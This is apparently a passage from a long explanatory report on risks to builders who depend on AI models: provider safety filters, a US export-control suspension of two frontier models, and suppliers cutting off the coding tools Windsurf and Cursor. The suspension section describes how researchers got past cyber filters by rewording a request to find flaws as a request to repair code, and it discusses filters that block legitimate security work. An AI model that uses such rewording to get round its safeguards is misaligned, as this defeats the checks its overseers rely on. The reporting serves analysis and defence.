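| June 9 | Usually Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8, if it agrees |
| June 12 | Fable 5 unavailable | Fable 5 unavailable | Fable 5 unavailable | Fable 5 unavailable |
| July 1 | Usually an Opus model | An Opus model | Opus 4.8 more often than before | Opus 4.8, if it agrees |
| August 7 | Usually Fable 5 | Opus 5 | As in July | As in July |
| September 1, on Fable 5.1 | Usually Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Usually Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8, if it agrees |

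Requests from the medical company's protein feature never reached the model named in its settings. Its lab-result feature improved in August without any work by the company, but any tests it had run in June mostly measured Opus 4.8. The security company probably got worse service in July than in June. Flaw-finding didn't become dependable until September, and the company had to switch to a new model name to get it, because Anthropic announced the looser cyber filters for Fable 5.1.

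### When the answer depends on who asks

Both companies could also apply to have some of the filters lifted. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program reduces cyber filters for vetted security teams. In September it covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Fable. By November, when Mythos 5.2 was released, it covered Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A Life Sciences Verification Program reduces biology filters for vetted biologists but leaves their cyber filters in place.

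Under these programmes, two companies can send the same request to the same weights and get different results. A security company that qualifies gets an exploit written by a Mythos model, while a competitor that doesn't gets a refusal or a weaker model's attempt. Qualifying depends on more than the quality of a company's work. When Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organisations and was coordinating with the US government on wider access, so an equally careful team in Europe had to wait.

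OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The Context (2026) describes the two companies' programmes as one template, in which users must verify their identity and get advance approval to use stronger capabilities. A security firm that builds on either company's models has to stay in good standing with the provider, in addition to maintaining its own software.

The provider can also use what it withholds from others. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results from the company's Mythos and Opus models at a time when it blocked life-science research tasks for customers of its most capable model. Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests fixes, runs on Mythos and is open to every customer of Anthropic's enterprise plan. The imaginary security company's tool does much the same job, but that company can use Mythos only if Anthropic approves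 it. There is a safety argument for this arrangement, since Anthropic controls what its own product does with the model and a person reviews each fix, but it still leaves a builder competing with its supplier on unequal terms.

### Broad filters against narrow ones

Anthropic's main argument for broad filters is that people the filters don't affect get the model sooner. It estimated that waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed the release by "weeks or months". The narrower biology filter arrived about two months after the launch, which supports the estimate. With a delay, coders would have waited two more months for Fable 5, and biologists would have been no better off because they could use Opus 4.8 either way.

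A margin also limits the damage when somebody gets past the filter. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and with a wide margin that behaviour is likely to be harmless. Anthropic says the Amazon finding is of this kind. The argument is stronger in biology, where one success by a weapons developer could do more harm than interrupting a very large number of homework questions. The evidence that the filters resist jailbreaks is good but not conclusive. An outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour) in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

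The case for filtering is weaker for ordinary security work. Blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw protects nobody if an attacker can find it with another model, and Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix such flaws. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before the launch, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. If they move to a model with weaker filters, broad filtering loses Anthropic business without making anyone safer.

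It is easier to judge whether a filter should be visible than how broad it should be. Hiding the limit on AI research may have allowed a narrower filter. But a customer who sees a refusal can rephrase the request, appeal or use another model, while one who gets a secretly weakened answer may build on it. Serious competitors would probably have noticed the poor results and gone elsewhere, so the limit would have misled mainly those who trusted the model.

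Stability conflicts with security more directly. A provider can give notice before it loosens a filter, but notice of a tightening would tell attackers how long they have left to exploit the weakness. Anthropic plans to start deploying countermeasures to the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. A builder whose product handles requests close to what the filters block should therefore expect sudden changes. Anthropic could make these changes easier to diagnose by numbering each version of a filter, as it does with models, and returning that number with every answer. The security company could then have seen on July 1 that its tool was behaving differently because of a new filter, not a bug in its own code.

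## The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic chose Fable 5's filters itself, but it took the model offline because of a US government order. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and its less filtered version, Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company to keep foreign nationals from using either model. By about 10 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic had switched both off for everyone. The department let a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the rest of the order on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government had caused the suspension of general access to a model.

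### From Amazon's tests to Commerce's letter

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also resells its models. Soon after the launch, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to give help that the filters should have blocked, and Amazon told Anthropic. The government then learned of this almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a White House call about something else, and officials asked him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other labs' models. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

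Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic got. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. call, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

Anthropic kept the models running. At 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. He gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

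### When using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

US export rules cover technology as well as goods. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident. If a chip designer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a Brazilian colleague on a work visa, their employer has exported the blueprints to Brazil.

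To apply this to Fable 5, Commerce had to treat the model as controlled technology and treat use of it through an API as a release of that technology. Both steps were new, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under the rules, technology means information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify any such item. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously held, in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters didn't think BIS already had it.

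Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". A release normally means that a foreigner obtains something that reveals the technology, such as source code. A Fable 5 user sends a question, gets an answer and never sees the weights. Commerce could reply that a foreign lab can use enough answers to copy the model's abilities by distillation, which Anthropic itself has complained about. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every answer one.

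The order's reach is even harder to defend. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but his order also covered people from countries not on the list, such as Canada. Mayer Brown acknowledges that the models' reported hacking abilities give some basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

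Commerce could have relied on a narrower legal theory. Rozenshtein suggests that some individual answers, such as information that would help a hostile state mount a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. An order on that basis would have covered a working exploit but not a repaired login page. Lutnick's letter instead applied to the models as a whole.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan after its publication that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". The published text supports Bullock's view. The legal doubts made no difference on the night of the suspension, because keeping the models running to test them would have risked criminal penalties.

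### Why a rule about nationality stopped everyone

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An API key identifies an account, not the citizenship of the person using it. Suppose one programmer at the six-person firm is a Canadian on a work visa. Anthropic could have blocked the firm's key and cut off five Americans, or left it working and risked an illegal export whenever the Canadian ran the agent. The firm's own users raise the same problem, and Anthropic knows even less about them. Blocking foreign IP addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

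An article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) argues that officials weren't trying to cut Europe off, and that the focus on foreigners was probably a by-product of the only legal tool they had ready. The 1 p.m. call supports this, because officials had asked Anthropic to take the models down altogether. The rule they used didn't apply to Americans on paper, but it led to the worldwide shutdown they had wanted.

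Two weeks later, Commerce got round the problem by exempting a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick attached the list to his letter of June 26, and that the exemption also covered the organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic then had to check only whether an organisation was on the list, which included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). This works for a product with a few vetted customers, but it would have been little use for Fable 5, which anyone could buy.

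### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the government, to review Amazon's report. According to her account, summarised in *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), the researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. The model refused to look for security problems in the code but wrote patches when they asked for repairs in ordinary terms. It had to find the flaws to patch them, so an attacker could use the same kind of request to locate flaws. Moussouris thought nobody could prevent this without making the model less useful to defenders, who need the same help.

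In its June 12 statement, Anthropic described the result as a few minor, already known flaws. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is a more serious finding.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and many weaker ones found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. The Kimi K2.7 result matters most for the order because no US department can recall open weights.

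Anthropic ran these tests itself and reported only which models could do the tasks, not how often they succeeded. But Moussouris reached a similar view, and about 100 security professionals named GPT-5.5, Claude Opus and Sonnet models, and Kimi in an open letter as among the models that could do such reviews. Mythos 5's advantage, however, is in turning difficult flaws into attacks. An exploit that Haiku 4.5 can write is not evidence of whether the technique could unlock that ability.

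Commerce has not published a competing test. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them "extraordinarily strong". If this accurately describes their view of the old safeguards, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency order.

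### The case for the order and the case against it

The day after the shutdown, Trump administration adviser David Sacks gave the government's account on X, according to Tom's Hardware. He said a partner that both sides trusted had bypassed the barrier between a consumer product and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused, and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw.

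An official told Axios that the administration singled out one company because it saw Mythos as the first model above a danger threshold. The official said anyone releasing a model at that level would have to go through the government, so that the government could harden its own defences first. On this view, it matters little that weaker models can repeat Amazon's demonstration, because the danger lies in what else Fable 5 might do if its filters fail.

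Anthropic replied that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, that it had admitted this about Fable 5 at launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It believed that recalling models over findings like this one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and heard no objection. Anthropic objected that the order came without written evidence or a legal process for deciding such cases. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, and Amodei had argued for such a power earlier that month.

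Anthropic has the better evidence on the Amazon finding. The government's broader worry is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and a recall after that might come too late.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Fortune (2026) also mentions reported concern about unauthorised Chinese access. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the administration had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

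This would explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. The cyberdefenders who used Mythos 5 already had Anthropic's permission to do work that Fable 5's filters block, so a way past those filters gave them little. But if officials mainly feared that Mythos would reach China, they had a narrower remedy. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecoms firm's access to Mythos at the government's request a few weeks earlier.

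### How the shutdown reached customers

Customers of resellers also lost the model, though the letter went only to Anthropic. The table shows when four companies posted notices.

| Company | Role | Notice posted (Eastern time) | Time after the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer | 8:50 p.m. | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud reseller | 9:26 p.m. | 4 hours 5 minutes |
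| APIYI | Reseller supplied through AWS | 10:25 p.m. | 5 hours 4 minutes |
| Netlify | Web host with a gateway to AI models | 4:25 a.m. on June 13 | 11 hours 4 minutes |

The first time comes from IsDown's copy of Anthropic's status page, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). According to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), AWS wrote that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". APIYI (2026) paused its own supply because AWS had paused its supply. APIYI's customers got an error from Amazon's Bedrock service indicating that the call had used up its three attempts. Commerce's decision had reached them through Anthropic, AWS and APIYI.

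The same day, GitHub removed Fable 5 from every version of Copilot, its widely used coding assistant, including the mobile app and the plug-ins for popular code editors. Few Copilot users are likely to have depended on the model by then, because GitHub (2026) had planned a gradual rollout and its business customers had the model only if an administrator had switched it on. Netlify's notice, which Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) preserves, confirmed that requests to Fable 5 were failing. Netlify marked the incident as resolved on June 15, more than two weeks before the model returned, so a developer who checked only the incident's status would have wrongly concluded that the model was available again.

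Opus 4.8 was still running and was an obvious substitute for most customers. The software company Cosmic switched its customers' automated workflows to Opus 4.8, according to its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. Cosmic offered Fable 5 again as soon as it returned, but the workflows stayed on Opus 4.8 until customers changed them back. Customers who didn't notice could therefore go without Fable 5 for much longer than 18 days.

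The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that switching models could also raise legal questions. It advised companies to check whether their promises to customers, data rules and testing procedures allowed a different model, and to record which substitute they had used and when. It also told them to look for aliases and fallback settings that might still point to Fable 5.

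Anthropic logged elevated errors on Opus 4.8, the substitute model, about 73 minutes after announcing the suspension and four more times over the next four days (IsDown, 2026). The log gives no cause. A sudden rush of Fable 5 customers might have caused the errors, but Anthropic had also logged errors on several models in the days before the suspension.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on June 23. Legion is a US company that makes tools for litigators and employs developers in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that it couldn't regain lost ground in such a fast-moving field, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It also claimed a "contractual right and license" to a model that was "integral" to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech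 sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). However, Anthropic's standard terms let Anthropic end a service immediately on legal grounds.

Legion's claim of existential harm is hard to believe, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, Legion could still use Opus 4.8, and every rival had lost Fable 5 too. The suit might have decided whether using a model through an API is an export, but Legion dropped it after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never ruled.

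### The terms of the return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend to begin talks, which had stalled by June 16. Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the evidence, the criteria for lifting the order, and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the export-control statute requires for emerging technologies. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters didn't need one.

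Before Commerce lifted the order, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. It also promised designated officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The classifier didn't resolve the fear that somebody would find a worse jailbreak. If that fear prompted the order, the promises of early access and quick reports probably mattered more than the classifier.

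Anthropic also began drafting a shared scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on added capability, because weaker models could produce the same results, and high on ease of discovery, because it needed only an ordinary request. A government that looked mainly at ease of discovery could still treat the technique as an emergency, even though Anthropic considered it minor.

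Anthropic's direct customers got Fable 5 back first. Customers who bought it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had lost it within hours of the letter, but they waited a little longer to get it back because each cloud company had to restore access in turn.

The order also affected companies that had received no letter. An executive order of June 2 had asked developers to voluntarily share powerful models with the government before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't take part. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners. A person familiar with the matter had told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

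### Speed and precision

The government and Anthropic removed a model from worldwide use in under five hours on a Friday evening, without a court order or an agreed account of the facts. They probably spent part of that time arguing, since Amodei and others were still talking to officials after learning that controls were coming. The shutdown itself may have taken much less time. Customers got no notice, and the order also affected people who had never dealt with Anthropic, because each reseller depended on the one above it.

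Anthropic could shut down two models and leave the rest running, but it could not tell which users were foreign, and the order did not try to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Someone in Ohio using Fable 5 to write payroll software therefore lost access too. Tools that could make finer distinctions came later. The list of approved organisations took two weeks, and the new classifier took about two and a half weeks. The classifier targeted one technique and still caught harmless coding requests. The shutdown was so fast partly because nobody had to decide who or what to exempt.

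No one knows whether the suspension made anyone safer. Attackers and defenders both lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, but attackers could still use the other models that had matched it on Amazon's tasks. No public evidence shows that the suspension prevented an attack, or that anyone had used the technique in one.

The disruption to customers is also a poor guide to the effects of a future order. They had used Fable 5 for three days, and many still had prompts and test results for the older model they went back to. If the order had covered Opus 4.8 and every other Claude model, AWS and GitHub could not have told their customers to use other Claude models instead, and firms like Cosmic would have spent the weekend moving their customers' work to another company's models.

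## Windsurf and Cursor lose their model suppliers

The order against Fable 5 affected all of the model's customers at once, but a supplier can also cut off a single customer. Anthropic did this in 2025, and OpenAI announced in 2026 that it would, in each case because of who was acquiring the customer.

Windsurf and Cursor are code editors with built-in AI. Each offers models from several developers, pays those developers for tokens and charges its own users a subscription. In early June 2025, Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, two weeks after Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company. SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops the Grok models.

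### Under a week against 76 days

With less than a week's notice, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Cognition, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability*, 2025). Windsurf could still buy some capacity from other companies that host Claude, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice. The statement was originally Windsurf's, but it now appears under Cognition's name because Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, later bought the company.

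Windsurf kept the Claude 3.x models available to paying users, with a warning about possible shortages, but removed direct access for free and trial users. It also cut the rate it charged for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage people to use that model. Users could get the newer Claude Sonnet 4 in Windsurf only through their own Anthropic accounts.

The 30 days' notice in Anthropic's current standard terms may not have applied. Windsurf may have had different terms, or Anthropic may have been free to reduce capacity without ending the contract.

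Cursor had a negotiated contract with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control, meaning a new owner for Cursor. OpenAI proposed to end supply on November 12, 76 days after the notice, and said this was the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor would keep its existing OpenAI models but get no new ones, starting with Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

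### What the suppliers and customers said

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the reported sale was the main reason for cutting Windsurf's access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan thought it "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that computing power was short and that Anthropic wanted to use what it had for lasting partnerships. The shortage may well have been real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic cut off Windsurf in particular. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may also have wanted to keep text written by Claude from reaching OpenAI, where it could help train a competing model.

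Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and had told Anthropic it wanted to keep recommending Claude. It warned that Anthropic's conduct would "harm many in the industry, not just Windsurf". OpenAI didn't own Windsurf at that point, so Anthropic had cut off a customer over a sale that might not happen.

OpenAI explained that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, and gave two examples from Musk's other companies. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it. Earlier in 2026, Musk had acknowledged under oath that xAI trained models on OpenAI data in violation of OpenAI's terms, as Techzine also reports. OpenAI added that Astra's abilities gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used its models.

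The admission about xAI is good evidence for OpenAI's worry, since a coding tool with millions of users would give its owner many model outputs to learn from. But OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule in nearly four years as a customer, and it praised Cursor's team. Most account closures follow an alleged breach by the customer or concern the customer's location. Cursor was to lose access to OpenAI's models as a precaution against its new owner.

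OpenAI also had a less principled reason to be wary of Musk, who had sued the company for $150 billion. He lost in May, when a jury found that he had filed too late. Musk responded to the notice by saying "I couldn't care less," Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory. He said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and the two companies were talking. He also said Cursor had treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure for years, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*.

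Within hours of OpenAI's notice, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. A year earlier, Anthropic had thought it odd to sell Claude to a competitor. SpaceX was also a competitor, but Shah and Kalia note that it had a partnership with Anthropic. Anthropic evidently doesn't apply a general rule against supplying companies that build their own models.

### Bring your own key

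Both tools also let users reach a missing model through an option called "bring your own key". The user opens an account with the model's developer, creates an API key and pastes it into the tool's settings. The tool still assembles the prompts and edits the files, but the developer bills the user directly.

Using their own key can greatly change what users pay. OpenAI would have charged Cursor users its standard rates. At those rates, a light user's requests might come to $5 a month and a heavy user's to $60, three times the price of a $20 subscription, plus anything the tool still charges. Windsurf's free users had paid nothing for Claude 3.x, and using their own key meant they would start paying Anthropic.

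A user's own key also doesn't work everywhere in the product. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, lists what an OpenAI key could not run in Cursor:

- Tab, which suggests code as the user types
- Auto, which picks a model for each request
- agents that work in the cloud, and automations
- Cursor's command-line version, and its interface for other programs

These features use model access that goes through Cursor. A programmer with a key could therefore still ask an OpenAI model to repair a login page, but could not leave a cloud agent running on that model overnight. Users could also install OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor. They would keep the editor and their OpenAI model, but Codex would replace Cursor's agent, the part of the product that competes most directly with OpenAI.

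Users who supply their own API keys no longer depend on the tool maker's contract, though the model developer can still close their accounts. OpenAI was willing to allow this, which suggests it objected mainly to a large supply contract with SpaceX and less to its models' answers appearing in software that SpaceX owned.

### What happened after the deadlines

Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude about six weeks after cutting it off. By July 16, 2025, all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, which Windsurf had previously been unable to offer without users' own API keys. Free users still had to bring a key. A few days earlier, OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf had fallen through and Cognition had agreed to buy the company instead, so Kaplan's main objection no longer applied. The timing strongly suggests that this is why Anthropic resumed supply.

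Cursor never lost its existing OpenAI models. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when November 12 arrived. On December 2 the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build that week. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) confirms the reversal. The product now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

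Cursor's biggest loss was probably access to new models. OpenAI released the first GPT-6 models in September, and if it kept to its notice, Cursor's subscribers waited until December for them. Cursor sells a choice of the best coding models, so such a delay could matter more than losing an old model.

OpenAI credits the agreement to technical progress by both companies and says it includes stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs. Such protections would address the fear that SpaceX might train Grok on those outputs. The cancellation window in the earlier contract may also explain why OpenAI gave notice before reaching the agreement. If OpenAI had let the window pass, it would have lost a chance to get out of supplying a competitor on terms it had agreed with an independent start-up. By giving notice, it kept that chance and put pressure on SpaceX to accept new terms. OpenAI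 hasn't said that this was its plan, but it got a stricter contract without cutting the supply.

### Buying from a competitor

Windsurf and Cursor bought their most important input, AI models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose own products, Claude Code and Codex, compete for the same users. The investor Tunguz wrote in April 2026, before the sale, that Cursor's dependence on such suppliers put pressure on its profit margins. Fortune (2026) reported that some investors thought Cursor would have to improve its unit economics, meaning what it earns and spends on each user, before it could go public.

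Suppose a tool charges $20 a month per user and pays its model supplier $15 of that for tokens. Answering the requests costs the supplier $6 in computing. If the supplier then sells a similar tool for $14, it still covers its computing costs, but the first tool can't match that price without losing a dollar a month on every user, even before paying staff. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze, and the supplier can do it without refusing to sell anything.

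A complete cut-off is riskier. With the same numbers, the supplier earns $9 a month from each user it reaches through the other company's tool. If its own tool costs $20, it earns $14 from each user who moves there. A cut-off therefore gains the supplier $5 a month for each user who follows the model and loses it $9 for each user who stays with the old tool and picks another model. At least 65 of every 100 users would have to follow the model for the supplier to earn more than before. That seems unlikely when users can change models in the old editor with a click.

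IDC (2026) saw OpenAI's notice as a turning point that made model access "a competitive instrument". It argued that the notice strengthened Codex by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models, and gave SpaceX a stronger reason to build Cursor around Grok. The claim about SpaceX still looks right, because a buyer that has received one such notice has to plan for another. The claim about Codex looks weaker since the December agreement. Only about 5% of Cursor's traffic was at stake, so OpenAI had few users to win over and probably had more to gain from keeping its outputs away from xAI.

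### Is there a duty to supply?

Companies are generally free to choose their customers. The US Supreme Court affirmed this in the Colgate case of 1919, with an exception for a company that is trying to create or keep a monopoly. In Aspen Skiing (1985), it upheld a verdict against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas. The company had ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that owner lift tickets even at full price. Turning down profitable sales suggested that it was accepting a loss to hurt a competitor. But in Trinko (2004), the court described Aspen Skiing as at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability. It worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and that judges would end up setting prices and terms.

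EU law goes further. In Commercial Solvents (1974), the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant maker of a chemical committed an abuse when it stopped supplying an existing customer because it wanted to make the finished product, a tuberculosis drug, itself. The facts resemble those of a model developer that launches a coding tool and then stops supplying another toolmaker. But in Bronner (1998), the court set a strict test, under which a refusal to supply is an abuse only if the customer cannot do without the supply, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from that customer, and the supplier has no objective justification. In 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to let a car-charging app work with Android Auto, the court relaxed the first condition for digital platforms that the owner built for outside developers to use as well, which might include model APIs.

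Windsurf and Cursor would still have had trouble winning, because these rules bind only companies with great market power. Cursor sent about 95% of its traffic to models other than OpenAI's, and its owner had a leading model of its own. Windsurf had a better argument, since many people thought Claude was the best coding model in mid-2025. But The Decoder judged the top models very close in quality by then, and Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity elsewhere. A claim would be much stronger if one developer got so far ahead that no coding tool could sell without its model.

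The suppliers could also defend their conduct by arguing that a duty to sell to everyone would require them to supply companies that copy their models by distillation, and would give them less reason to spend billions on new ones. OpenAI could add that it is accountable for what happens with a model as capable in cybersecurity as Astra. These are serious reasons, but a court would ask whether a milder measure would have been enough. The December agreement suggests that one would have been in Cursor's case, although SpaceX might not have accepted the new terms without the threat.

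Both disputes ended within months, too soon for a court to settle these questions. In July 2024, the EU, UK and US competition authorities had published a joint statement on AI that listed fair dealing among its principles but imposed no duty to supply a model.

The EU's Data Act also regulates switching between cloud providers. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) explains that since September 2025 cloud customers can leave a provider on two months' notice and move their assets within 30 days. From January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. When OpenAI gave its notice, nobody had ruled on whether a model API counts as a cloud service under these rules. The rules would have been little help to Cursor's users anyway, because they protect customers who want to leave and don't cover a supplier that withdraws. European developers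 had only the notice period in a contract they had never seen, between two American companies.

### Why Cursor was in a stronger position

Neither company could rely on the law, so each depended on what it could negotiate and what else it could offer its users.

| | Windsurf, June 2025 | Cursor, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and price | OpenAI, $3 billion, reported but not completed | SpaceX, $60 billion, completed |
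| Time to prepare | Less than a week | 76 days, later extended |
| Models at risk | Most direct supply of Claude 3.x | All OpenAI models, about 5% of traffic |
| Main substitutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude through other hosts | Claude, Gemini, Grok, Cursor's own models |
| Other suppliers' response | Sold it some extra capacity | Anthropic offered more computing power for Claude |

Fortune put Cursor's valuation at almost $30 billion at the end of 2025 and reported talks at $50 billion the following spring, before SpaceX bought the company. Cursor was one of the largest buyers of other companies' models, so a supplier that dropped it lost a lot of business to competing suppliers. The same dispute could have done far more damage to a smaller product, according to Popular AI.

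Work on its own models also helped Cursor. In July 2026, SpaceX released Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor, and offered it on every Cursor plan. Musk called it an "Opus-class model", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At launch it wasn't available in the EU, so users there had one fewer substitute. The Next Web concluded that OpenAI's notice hurt Cursor less than it would have in June, before Grok 4.5 came out. Windsurf had released its first coding models, the SWE-1 family, only weeks before it lost access to Claude, and it promoted Gemini as the alternative.

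Windsurf insisted that its real strength lay elsewhere, in how well the product understood existing code and in its previews, reviews and security. "It is not hard to build a model wrapper," it wrote. Its actions point to a greater dependence on Claude than this suggests, since it kept looking for more capacity and went on offering the models to anyone with a key. (How much of a product survives on a different model is something a builder can test.)

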